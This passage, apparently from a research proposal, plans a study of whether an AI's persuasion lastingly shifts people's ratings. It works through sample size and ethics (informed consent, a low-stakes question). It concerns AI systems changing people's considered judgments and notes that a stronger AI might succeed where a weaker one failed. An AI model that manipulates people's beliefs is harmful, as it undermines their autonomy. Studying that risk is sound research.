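The experiment would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. Two points is about the size of the lasting effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. About half as many people would be enough if initial ratings predicted final ones well. Finding no difference would not show that the target is safe, because a stronger AI might succeed where this one failed. The researchers would also need to get informed consent at the start and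 use a low-stakes question, since anyone whose considered judgment had changed might see no reason afterwards to change it back.
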